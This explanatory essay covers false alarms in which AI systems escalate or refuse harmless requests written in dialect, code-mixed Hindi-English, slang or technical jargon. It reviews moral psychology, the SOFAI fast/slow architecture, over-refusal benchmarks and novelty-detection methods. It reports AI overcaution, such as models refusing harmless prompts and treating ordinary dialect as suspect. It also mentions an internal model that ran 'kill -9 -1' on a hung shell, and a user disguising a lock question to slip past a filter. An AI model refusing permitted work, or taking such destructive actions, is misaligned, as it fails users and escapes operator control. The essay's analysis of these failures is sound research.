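# False alarms in AI deliberation caused by unusual but harmless language

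## What triggers slow deliberation in people and in machines

In some AI systems, a fast component answers most requests at once, and the system escalates the rest, meaning it hands them to something slower or stricter: a longer chain of reasoning, a more cautious model, a human reviewer or a refusal. The trigger is the signal and threshold that determine which requests the system escalates. A false alarm, or spurious escalation, happens when the system escalates a request that is written unusually but raises no moral difficulty. The request may use a dialect, a mixture of languages, specialist vocabulary or an odd layout.

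Suppose a woman in Delhi asks an AI assistant, "How many days does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and gets an answer within a second. Her brother asks it the same question in an everyday mixture of Hindi and English: "Yaar, cooked rice fridge mein kitne din tak theek rehta hai?" The assistant's monitor scores how much each message differs from its training data. The brother's message scores high, so it goes to a stricter model, and he gets back a question about why he wants to know. The designers wanted extra care for requests that are hard to judge, but the trigger they built responds to vocabulary and spelling.

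Few researchers have measured this kind of handover directly. Most of the evidence comes from related measurements of novelty detectors, safety classifiers and refusal rates. The idea that unfamiliar cases deserve slower thought comes from psychology and is older than any of these systems.

### Unfamiliar moral problems

A dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene applied this division to morality. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible, while manual mode is conscious reasoning from explicit rules, which is flexible but inefficient. People need both, and Greene told Harvard Magazine that the trick is knowing when to use each.

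Greene's own answer, in a 2014 article, is the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. A gut reaction is only as good as the experience behind it, which can come from genes, culture, or personal trial and error. If none of these has provided experience with a kind of problem, a reliably good instinct about it would be a miracle. So people who face an unfamiliar moral problem should rely less on automatic emotion and more on conscious reasoning.

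Greene's second claim is more contentious. According to Dale's summary in *Neurons and normativity*, he argues that neuroscience ties consequentialist judgements (those that weigh outcomes) to manual mode and deontological judgements (those that respect duties and rights) to the automatic settings, so people should trust the consequentialist ones more on unfamiliar problems. The evidence for that tie is mixed. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 Japanese undergraduates whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The share who said yes fell from 52.9% when they answered by intuition to 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion, whereas Greene's claim implies that it should rise with deliberation. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* found that a heavier mental load had no significant overall effect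 on such choices. The designer of an escalating system doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the design relies only on Greene's first claim, that unfamiliar cases deserve slower thought.

Dale's critique focuses on the harder problem of what counts as "unfamiliar". The lecture slides *fast unreliable* give the examples of cartoons and point-light displays, in which viewers see a few moving dots as a walking person. Neither resembles anything in our evolutionary past, yet fast perception copes with both. Perhaps cartoons are familiar in some sense that nobody has yet identified, or perhaps they are unfamiliar and artists pick the cases in which the fast process happens to give the result they want. The problem is worse in ethics, because nobody knows in much detail how moral intuitions work, so nobody can predict where they will fail. An engineer who wants to follow Greene's advice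 therefore needs a measurable proxy for unfamiliarity, such as the distance between a message and the training text, which is easy to compute.

### Text that is hard to read

Greene's principle covers when people ought to deliberate, but not what in fact makes them do it. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) proposed that difficulty of processing works as an alarm, regardless of the problem's content. In their influential account, people who find something hard to take in come to distrust their first answer and reason more carefully.

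In their best-known experiment, Alter's team gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and students must find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Students who read the test in clear black type solved 1.90 of the three problems on average, while those who read it in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45. Alter's team argued that the second group mistook the strain of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

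The finding reached several bestselling books, but it has not held up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. The average score was 1.43 in normal type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type. The paper also traced the original effect to a single problem about machines making widgets. In the original experiment, 16 of 20 students solved it in the hard-to-read type, but only 4 of 20 did in the clear type. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the clear-type group had probably done unusually badly by chance.

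Alter and two of the original co-authors replied that only able people could benefit, because extra thought doesn't help someone who can't do the sum. Meyer and colleagues tested this reasonable defence several ways. Yale students showed no benefit, and neither did people with high scores on an intelligence test or the 2,145 participants who solved all three sums on the reflection test once a hint had ruled out the tempting answers. The hard-to-read type did slow people a little, from about 50 seconds to 53. It is unclear whether they spent the extra seconds reasoning or just reading, but one experiment measured pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, and found no difference. The wider theory also rests on other tasks, and some of those results may survive. On logical syllogisms, one later attempt to reproduce the effect succeeded and four failed.

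### Dilemmas in a foreign language

A foreign language is a much stronger disturbance than a font, and early results showed a large effect. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push a heavy man into its path. Of 725 participants, 18% of those who read the dilemma in their native language said they would push him, against 44% of those who read it in a foreign one. The shift appeared both in Spanish speakers reading English and in English speakers reading Spanish, so the culture attached to one language cannot explain it. In the milder switch dilemma, where the participant diverts the train onto a track with one man on it, language made no difference (81% and 80% said they would do it).

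Psychologists have argued since then about the cause. Costa and colleagues favoured an emotional explanation, that a foreign language stirs less feeling and so makes pushing a man to his death less horrifying. The rival explanation, drawn from the font experiments, is that foreign text takes more effort to read and the effort makes people deliberate. Costa's team allowed that this might contribute. But participants who solved none of the three reflection sums, and so showed the least sign of deliberating, shifted by 27 percentage points, about as much as everyone else.

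The emotional account also has problems. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reported that a foreign language dulled emotion in both dilemmas, but that this did not explain the changed answers. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024) tested Venetian, a regional language that its speakers learn in infancy and that, according to earlier work, has as much emotional force for them as Italian. Venetian made people less inclined to follow moral rules, much as English did. The researchers attribute this to people forming their moral views in schools, public institutions and the media, where they seldom encounter either language. The finding matters for dialects because it separates how well someone knows a language from where they use it.

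Estimates of the effect have shrunk. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* cites a meta-analysis that found only a very small effect, and only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) tested 52 Catalan-dominant students who had been fluent in Spanish from early on. The language of the dilemma did not change their answers or their decision times.

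The paper closest to the question of triggers is *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026). Native English speakers read dilemmas in English or Spanish, gave an immediate answer, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. Psychologists call that rating the feeling of rightness, and many regard it as the trigger for deliberation in people, with a weaker feeling leading to more thought. In two studies with a total of 271 participants, language had no effect on the moral choices, but it did affect how long people took. In the second study the first decision took about 20 seconds in English and 32 in Spanish, though some of the difference is surely slower reading. In the first study Spanish also lowered the feeling of rightness and roughly doubled the odds that people would reverse their decision,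 but the second study reproduced neither result. In both studies, however, a weaker feeling of rightness went with longer reconsideration and more reversals.

According to Hu and colleagues' review, earlier research suggests that the feeling of rightness depends mostly on how easily an answer comes to mind and hardly at all on its content. If so, the human trigger has a fault similar to the one in the rice example.

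### A fast solver, a monitor and a slow solver

The SOFAI architecture (for Slow and Fast AI), from researchers at IBM and several universities, borrows the two-speed picture openly. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, described the sequence:

1. A fast solver, which relies on past experience, proposes an answer and attaches a confidence score.
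2. A monitor, the "metacognitive" module, makes a quick check. It accepts the answer if time or memory is short, or if the confidence is high enough given what the task is worth.
3. Otherwise the monitor estimates more carefully how much better the slow solver would do, and what running it would cost.
4. If the expected gain exceeds the cost, the slow solver takes over. If not, the fast answer stands.

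The slow solver starts only when the monitor calls it, and the designers do not assume that it is always better than the fast solver.

A tested version came in 2025, when Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, had the system find its way across a grid with hidden penalties. The monitor first computes its trust in the fast solver, which is the smaller of two numbers: the solver's confidence in the proposed move, and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint. It considers the slow solver if trust is no higher than a risk-aversion setting, or if the route so far has gone noticeably worse than usual. Provided there is time, and apart from an occasional random choice for the sake of exploration, it then calls the slow solver when

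expected extra reward ≥ (slow solver's expected running time ÷ time remaining) − *k*

where *k* is a correction that the system learns by replaying old routes with the slow solver alone. With the best of five fast solvers, the combined system took 70 milliseconds per route on average against 236 for the slow solver alone, and it also lost fewer points to penalties. Moving risk aversion from its lowest to its highest setting raised the slow solver's share of the work from 22% to 34% and cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per route.

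These tests contain no dialect and no moral question, and the trigger does not score novelty directly. Unfamiliarity affects it through experience, because in most versions the system used the fast solver more as its record of past moves grew. That is sensible on a grid, where the system does know little about a cell it has rarely visited. In language the same inference can fail, because a very common question can be put in rare wording. The 2021 paper set this difficulty aside by assuming enough past experience of exactly the same problem, and it did not discuss how similar two problems must be. The required similarity determines whether the brother's rice question counts as a new problem or as his sister's old one.

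*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the design to language, with an ordinary language model in the fast role and a reasoning model in the slow one. Some commercial products route requests in a similar way. Engineers can base the trigger on the fast model's confidence, as SOFAI does, or on a novelty detector, which scores how far an input lies from the training data.

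Using a model's confidence to trigger deliberation can go wrong in a related way. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested small, fast models on decisions in the video game Doom. Across all situations, one model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within a single kind of situation, the score dropped to 0.52. The model was confident about fights and doors and unsure about exits and items, and beyond that its confidence held almost no information about which answers were wrong. This was still useful in Doom, because the model did handle exits badly. A language system with the same pattern could send every request in a dialect to slow deliberation, including those the fast model had answered correctly.

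Slower reasoning does not always improve answers. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, varied the length of reasoning in seven language models and found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on highly uncertain questions, including open-ended dilemmas. The drop was clearest in the mid-sized and larger open models and less certain in the two frontier systems. Accuracy did not fall in this way on questions with definite answers.

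### Surface novelty and moral novelty

The word "unfamiliar" has been used for two separate properties. Surface novelty is unfamiliar language, dialect, spelling, format or vocabulary. Moral novelty is unfamiliarity in what is at stake, such as a new kind of harm, a new affected party or a new conflict between principles. Greene's advice concerns moral novelty. Either property can occur without the other, so there are four combinations. A trigger that responds only to wording gets two of them wrong, because it starts deliberation when only the wording is unfamiliar and fails to start it when only the stakes are.

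| Wording | What is at stake | Example | What the trigger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | "How many days does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" | Lets the fast answer through, correctly |
| Unusual | Familiar | "Yaar, cooked rice fridge mein kitne din tak theek rehta hai?" | Escalates for no good reason |
| Familiar | New | "My father has died. Should I have a chatbot made from his old messages, so that my children can talk to him?" | Lets the fast answer through, and misses a hard case |
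| Unusual | New | "Papa ab nahi rahe. Unke purane messages se chatbot banwa lun, taaki bachche unse baat kar sakein?" (the same question about the father) | Escalates, correctly |

The rice question in mixed Hindi and English is the spurious escalation. The plain English question about the dead father is the opposite failure: it isn't escalated, though it is the sort of request for which Greene recommended slow thought. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because a score that depends only on wording will be nearly the same for the two Hindi-English messages. Any threshold that sends the one about the father to slower reasoning will also send the one about rice.

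## Which unusual requests are morally ordinary

Identifying spurious escalations requires knowing which requests raise no moral difficulty. The rice question is an easy case, but a definition helps with harder ones. A request is morally ordinary if a competent judge who fully understood it would need no further moral reflection before giving the requested help.

The idea of a competent judge comes from *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's judge has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for his own prejudices and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. The judge's race and class don't matter, because they have no known connection with gaining knowledge. AI developers therefore have no special standing to judge requests from a community they know little about.

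The definition specifies full understanding to separate the effort of working out what a request means from the effort of deciding how to answer it. A judge who speaks no Nigerian Pidgin might spend an hour working out what a message means and then answer it at once. That request is morally ordinary, since all the effort went into understanding it. Rawls similarly counted a judgement as intuitive even if it followed a thorough inquiry into the facts.

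The words about giving help exclude plainly malicious requests. A judge would need no reflection to refuse to write a threatening letter, but that doesn't make the request ordinary. "Ordinary" also doesn't mean common. Hooker's *Moral Theory & its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action* describes everyday thought as routine and unexceptional. "Should I move my mother into a care home?" is an everyday question that can take weeks of moral reflection. People rarely ask about the melting point of rhenium, but answering requires no moral reflection.

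The definition assumes that some choices are already morally settled. Theories differ on what counts as a moral issue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) points out. A utilitarian who calculates afresh every time faces the same task of maximising utility in every choice, including the rice question. Most theories, including most versions of utilitarianism, leave room for settled cases that need no fresh thought.

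### The translation test

Since no judge understands every request perfectly, a practical substitute is the translation test. The AI restates the request faithfully in familiar words, keeping what the person wants, whom it affects and whether it is a question, a joke or a threat. If the case for caution no longer applies to the restated request, it probably depended on the wording.

When the two questions are restated in plain English, the brother's question about rice raises no concerns, but the one about making a chatbot from a dead father's messages is still just as hard.

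"Kill the child process" is nearly as simple. In computing, a process is a running program, a child process is one that another program started, and killing it means stopping it. The request therefore means "stop the program that this program started," which gives nobody a reason to hesitate. Chatbots have nonetheless refused requests with this kind of wording. *XSTest* (2023) is a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with dangerous-looking vocabulary, and according to Bocconi University's *Tackling exaggerated safety in large language models*, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless ones outright. Later models do much better. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports needless refusal rates on the same test of 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Refusal rates don't show how often a system would have passed such prompts to slower reasoning.

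Whether a model refuses harmless requests also depends on the examples from which it learns to refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 58% of XSTest's harmless prompts when its example refusals contained only a statement of refusal, and 81% when they contained only the reasons for refusing. Perhaps the reasons helped the model judge requests by more than their vocabulary.

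Not every use of "kill" is harmless by this test. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had tried the Linux command "kill -9 -1" when faced with a frozen system. Schmalbach explains in *An OpenAI Model Tried kill -9 -1 When Its Shell Hung* that this stops every process the user has permission to stop. The command timed out and did no damage, but it is just as alarming when described in plain English.

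Slang can also make a harmless remark look harmful, or hide a risk from outsiders. "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity" is a remark about cigarettes in British English. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found that Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, gave it a score for attacking an identity group about 70 percentage points above the share of LGBTQIA+ annotators who would have reported it. Replacing the slang with "cigarettes" shows that the remark is harmless. "Is mandy all right with sertraline?" sounds like a question about a friend, but restating it as "Is it safe to take ecstasy with my antidepressant?" reveals the risk.

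When a custom itself is unfamiliar, changing the vocabulary of a request is not enough to show that it is harmless. In highland Madagascar, some families open the family tomb every few years and wrap their ancestors' remains in fresh cloth. A woman who asks how much cloth to buy for her grandfather is asking an ordinary question about shopping. A literal restatement for outsiders would be "How much cloth do I need to wrap a body that I have taken out of a tomb?", which sounds like a confession to a crime. A faithful restatement must add that the tomb belongs to her family and that the ceremony honours the dead. Rawls's judge would look for those facts, since he may not judge other people's interests by his own preferences.

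But custom alone doesn't make a request morally ordinary. If a father asks how to arrange his fourteen-year-old daughter's wedding, an AI has reason to be cautious no matter how he words the request, even where such weddings are routine. Rawls wanted everyone concerned to have a fair chance to state their side, and that includes the girl.

### What restatement removes

Suppose a gay man asks an assistant to polish a birthday message that greets his gay best friend with an anti-gay slur. Members of many groups use slurs about themselves to express pride or camaraderie, a practice called reclamation. Restating the message with "gay man" in place of the slur makes it look harmless, but the same substitution would make a stranger's abuse look harmless too, because it removes both hostility and affection.

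Philosophers disagree about whether a better paraphrase could preserve what a pejorative word conveys. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* explains that Gottlob Frege thought "dog" and "cur" have the same sense and reference and differ only in emotional "colouring". The linguist Christopher Potts, quoted by Mildenberger in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, holds that speakers are never fully satisfied with a purely descriptive paraphrase of such words. *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* attributes some of these failures to differences in people's skill at paraphrasing. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, defends the view that a slur's offensiveness is part of its content, which suggests that a long enough paraphrase could spell it out.

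Even a perfect paraphrase of the birthday message would leave out who is speaking to whom, which affects how people judge it. Chance and colleagues asked members of the affected communities to judge 300 posts containing one of three slurs, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. For posts with the n-word, Perspective API in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it. Its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.14 if the author was not Black, and 0.42 if the author was.

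Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran eight newer systems on the same posts. One was WildGuard, a guard model, which is a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is safe. It flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it for chatbot conversations, not social media posts. Among the systems that accept written instructions, explaining reclamation improved the performance of some but worsened that of others. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, improved the most when given a note that reclaimed slurs were allowed, but it did so by becoming more lenient towards abuse as well.

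The birthday message is probably morally ordinary to a judge who knows both men and how they talk to each other. Other reclaimed uses are less clear, because community members often disagreed about the posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random answers, none of the questions that Chance and colleagues asked scored above 0.33. Annotators disagreed partly because they saw only the text, so they lacked the full understanding that the definition requires. But according to interviews, some disagreement also came from people's own histories with these words, and extra context wouldn't remove it. Rawls placed no confidence in a judgement on which competent people disagree, and by that standard some reclaimed uses remain morally difficult however much the judge knows.

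The speaker's identity matters in the slur example but not in the rice example, so no fixed list of surface features will work for every request. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) makes the same point about images. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that identifies objects should recognise the bed and ignore the kitchen.

Restating deliberately garbled text in plain language also removes evidence about the person's purpose. Say someone asks how to open a particular make of lock, but replaces letters with digits so that a filter won't recognise the question. Once restated, it looks like something a locked-out tenant might ask, with no sign of the attempt to hide it. This loss matters a good deal for borderline content like the lock question, but little for content that is dangerous in itself, because restatement exposes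 the danger.

Harmless writing is easy to mistake for concealment. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, a help page for an older model, warns that long instructions with intricate conditional logic may resemble attempts at obfuscation. Dialect may also look like concealment to a reader who doesn't know it, but the writer isn't hiding anything from people who speak it.

Describing a new moral question in familiar words can also prejudge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a surrogate motherhood contract is more like an agreement with a babysitter or one with a prostitute. Anyone who restates a question about surrogacy in terms of childcare, or of paying for the use of a body, has already taken a side.

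The translation test therefore needs another step. Whoever restates the request should list what the restatement dropped or added, and check whether any of it affects the decision. The friendship matters in the case of the birthday message, and the disguise matters in the case of the lock. Restating the brother's question removed only some Hindi, which doesn't affect the decision.

### Poor comprehension as a reason for caution

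All this supposes a judge who understands the request, and an AI system may not. That gives a designer a serious argument for treating unfamiliar wording with caution even when the request is morally ordinary:

1. Language models understand some varieties of language less well than others.
2. A model that misunderstands a request is more likely to answer it wrongly.
3. Unfamiliar wording is a sign that the model may have misunderstood.
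4. A system should be more cautious when its risk of error is higher.
5. So a system should be more cautious towards unfamiliar wording.

Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain't Right*, tested the first premise directly. They took factual questions in Standard American English and produced equivalents in two other varieties. One was African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety with about 30 million speakers in the United States. The other was West African Pidgin English, which an estimated 140 million people speak. An online tool produced the AAE versions and a trained translation model the Pidgin ones, and a speaker of these varieties reviewed the results. Three human raters then marked the answers that three models gave to 100 questions in each variety, 900 answers in all. Their agreement was high, at 0.889 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models gave the following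 shares of correct answers:

| Model | Standard American English | AAE | West African Pidgin English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| Grok 2 | 44% | 45% | 31% |

Accuracy was low throughout, partly because the models didn't see the passages the questions were based on and partly because some reference answers were out of date. None of the differences for AAE was statistically significant. For Pidgin, the drops for GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 were significant, but Gemini's was not. After a standard correction for the six comparisons, only Grok's drop on Pidgin would remain significant. Some of the machine-translated Pidgin may have been unnatural, and all three models are now several generations old.

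The study gives moderate support to the first premise for Pidgin and very little for AAE. The AAE result also weakens the third premise, because it shows that wording can differ from Standard American English without hurting the model's performance much. The scores also mix comprehension with knowledge, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge, since a model can understand a question and not know the answer. But some errors were clearly misreadings. One model took "Chai", a West African interjection, for a scientist's name in a question about NASA. In another case, a model answered a question about Kennedy's vice president correctly, but in German.

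The second premise is hard to dispute, but "cautious" can mean either taking more care to understand a request or being suspicious of the person who made it. A risk of misunderstanding justifies only the extra care, because a model's poor grasp of Pidgin isn't evidence of what the speaker intends. Similarly, a doctor who can't follow a patient's dialect has reason to call an interpreter, but not to suspect the patient of seeking drugs. Suspicion would need evidence about speakers, such as evidence that attackers favour a particular language.

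Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* recommends that when a request lacks crucial information, a model ask for clarification or cover several possible meanings in its answer. The same approach suits a request that the model only half understands. In the rice example, the stricter model asked the brother why he wanted to know, but no reply about his motives would clear up a misunderstanding of his question. Asking "Do you mean cooked rice kept in the fridge?" would have done so. In the study by Coggins and colleagues, the models rarely indicated that they hadn't understood, and usually attempted an answer.

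Longer reasoning helps only if the model uses it to work out what the request means. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) gives the example of a harmless question about stopping a computer process. One model began by judging the question unsafe and used the rest of its reasoning to justify refusing. A model trained with the paper's method began with the same judgment but went on to explain how to close the program.

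The risk of misunderstanding a message sometimes justifies escalation. If a parent asks in Pidgin how much paracetamol to give a baby, a misread number could be fatal. The system should check the meaning before answering, or pass the message to a model or a person who reads Pidgin better. Once the question is clear, the parent should get the same answer as one who wrote in Standard American English.

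## How novelty scores confuse wording with meaning

Judging whether a request is morally ordinary requires understanding it. A novelty detector instead scores how far the request is from the training data, using either the probability of its words or its position in a model's internal representation. Either score can rise as easily for an unfamiliar dialect as for an unfamiliar moral problem. The experiments behind these scores tested novelty detectors, mostly on images and English text, and none measured escalation.

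### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. Perplexity measures how surprising the whole text was. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens) )

Suppose a message has four tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.2. The perplexity is 5, as if there were five equally likely tokens at every step. Now replace one token with a dialect form that means the same thing but has a probability of 0.01. The perplexity more than doubles, to (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01)^(−1/4), or about 10.6. In a real model, the unexpected token would also change the probabilities of the tokens after it, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

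In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a detector by training a model to predict harmless conversations, then using the average perplexity of each new conversation as its novelty score.

Averaging over tokens prevents long texts from looking strange merely because they are long. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested a detector that was supposed to treat newsgroup posts as familiar and film reviews as unfamiliar. When it used raw probability, without averaging, it got this backwards in over 99% of comparisons because the reviews were much shorter.

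Averaging hides isolated oddities, so one dialect word among forty would raise the perplexity only from 5 to 5.4. Feng's team saw this dilution in conversations where only a few tokens were unusual. Dilution gives little protection to someone who writes in a dialect throughout. If half the tokens have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is about 22, however long the message is.

### Distance from familiar examples

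Inside a model, each message becomes a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Messages that the model treats alike tend to land close together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new point *h* lies from the centre *μ* of the familiar points, allowing for how much those points vary in each direction:

distance² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. In the simplest case, the formula divides the deviation in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the training messages have a standard deviation of 10 in subject but only 1 in dialect. A shift of 5 in subject then adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while a shift of 5 in dialect adds 25. So the less dialect varies in the training text, the larger the distance assigned to messages from people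 who write in an unusual dialect. Real models seldom have a single direction for dialect, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature that hardly varied in training.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a novelty score for classifiers based on the distance to the nearest of several class centres. Feng's team used a single centre for all harmless conversations, and their detector flagged nearly all of a set of harmless Swahili conversations.

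The Mahalanobis distance assumes that familiar points form smooth, bell-shaped clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked this assumption on an image classifier and found that it failed. Their alternative scales every point to length 1 and measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training example:

*r*ₖ = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

In a test on small photographs, both methods were set to accept 95% of familiar images. The nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance.

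A nearest-neighbour score could raise fewer false alarms about dialects, because a small cluster of similar training examples is enough to make a message look familiar. But the cluster needs at least *k* members, and Sun's team used a *k* of 50 in that test. They also set the threshold using only familiar data, which is standard practice. A designer who accepts 95% of familiar messages therefore fixes the false positive rate at 5% only for people who write like the training data, and the rate for everyone else could be anything.

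Typicality scores address a different oddity, which is that the most probable outcome can itself be unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the likeliest single result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Results with around ten tails are typical. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. A batch of *N* inputs counts as typical if

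| −(1/*N*) × log *p*(inputs) − *H* | ≤ *ε*

where *H* is the model's entropy, its average surprise at data of the familiar kind, and *ε* is a small tolerance. The test flags inputs that are too predictable as well as those that are too surprising. That doesn't help a dialect speaker, whose messages are still too surprising.

### Background and semantic features

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same confusion when they used a model trained on known bacteria to detect DNA from unknown ones. The model's probabilities depended heavily on the share of the DNA letters that were G or C, so an unknown bacterium could look familiar because of its overall composition. The detector's AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, was 0.626, where guessing scores 0.5. A model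 trained on pictures of clothing scored only 0.091 when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, because it gave high probabilities to black background and the digits had more of it.

Ren's team therefore divided each input into a background part and a semantic part. If the two are independent,

*p*(input) = *p* × *p*(semantic)

A detector that uses only the product cannot distinguish a rare background from a rare meaning.

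*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) defines the division exactly for text. Background features have the same distribution whatever the correct label is, while the distribution of semantic features depends on the label. For a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, "movie" and "book" are background features and "beautifully" is a semantic one. A shift is called background or semantic according to which kind of feature changes. The division depends on the task, so "yaar" is semantic for a program that identifies languages but should be background for one that decides whether a question about rice needs moral thought.

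Arora's team compared two kinds of detector. The density-based one used perplexity from the language model GPT-2. The calibration-based one used a classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its preferred label. In theory, confidence ignores the background. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(label | input) ∝ *p*(semantic | label) × *p*(label)

and the background drops out because it is equally probable under every label. A simulation with 200 artificial features behaved as predicted. Confidence stayed at chance level however large the background shift was, while the density-based score improved as the shift grew.

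The team then tested 14 pairs of English datasets. Perplexity was the better detector in 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift, and confidence was better in both pairs with a semantic shift. Four of the pairs gave these AUROC scores:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
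| Long film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

The first row comes closest to spurious escalation. Perplexity separated business reviews from short film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier trained on those film reviews was slightly more accurate on business reviews (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%). A system that escalated based on perplexity would have escalated business reviews that the fast component was classifying well.

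Not every background shift was harmless. A classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy when the sentences came from a different source, and an alarm would have been useful. The new source also used two labels instead of three, so its semantic features had changed too.

Perplexity also failed to detect some changes in wording. When one word in each example had a random spelling error, its AUROC was 0.439, slightly worse than guessing. When "and true is true" was added five times, its AUROC was 0.196, because repetition makes text more predictable. These were small models from 2019, and none of the datasets compared dialects. The formulas suggest that newer models would behave similarly, but the size of the effect is unknown.

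Using confidence as the trigger would not fully solve the problem. A larger classifier was much better at detecting a background shift, perhaps because it had learned some background features, so its confidence might also vary with dialect. Arora's team also say that, for simplicity, their theory treats background and semantic features as separate. The anti-gay slur in the birthday message breaks that assumption, since the same word is both part of a community's style and a possible insult.

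### Subtracting the background

Ren's team tried to remove the background by training a second model to predict it. They took the original training data and randomly replaced some of the letters or pixel values, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroyed specific patterns but kept the overall composition. The likelihood ratio then compares the two models:

score = log *p*(input under main model) − log *p*(input under background model)

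A low likelihood score means that the input is unfamiliar to the model, but it doesn't show whether the wording or the meaning is unfamiliar. "Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" addresses a similar problem in images and DNA sequences by dividing the main model's probability for an input by that of a second model trained to capture only the background. If both models give the background the same probability, it cancels out. Using this ratio instead of the likelihood alone raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.091 to 0.996 for images of handwritten digits and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacterial DNA.

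Suppose that, in the four-token message, the main model gives each standard word a probability of 0.2 and the background model gives it 0.1, a ratio of 2. If they give the dialect word 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is still 2 and the dialect doesn't affect the score. But if the background model knows the dialect better and gives the word 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.2 and the message looks unfamiliar again. The correction works only if both models are equally bad at the dialect, which is an instance of a general condition that *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) notes.

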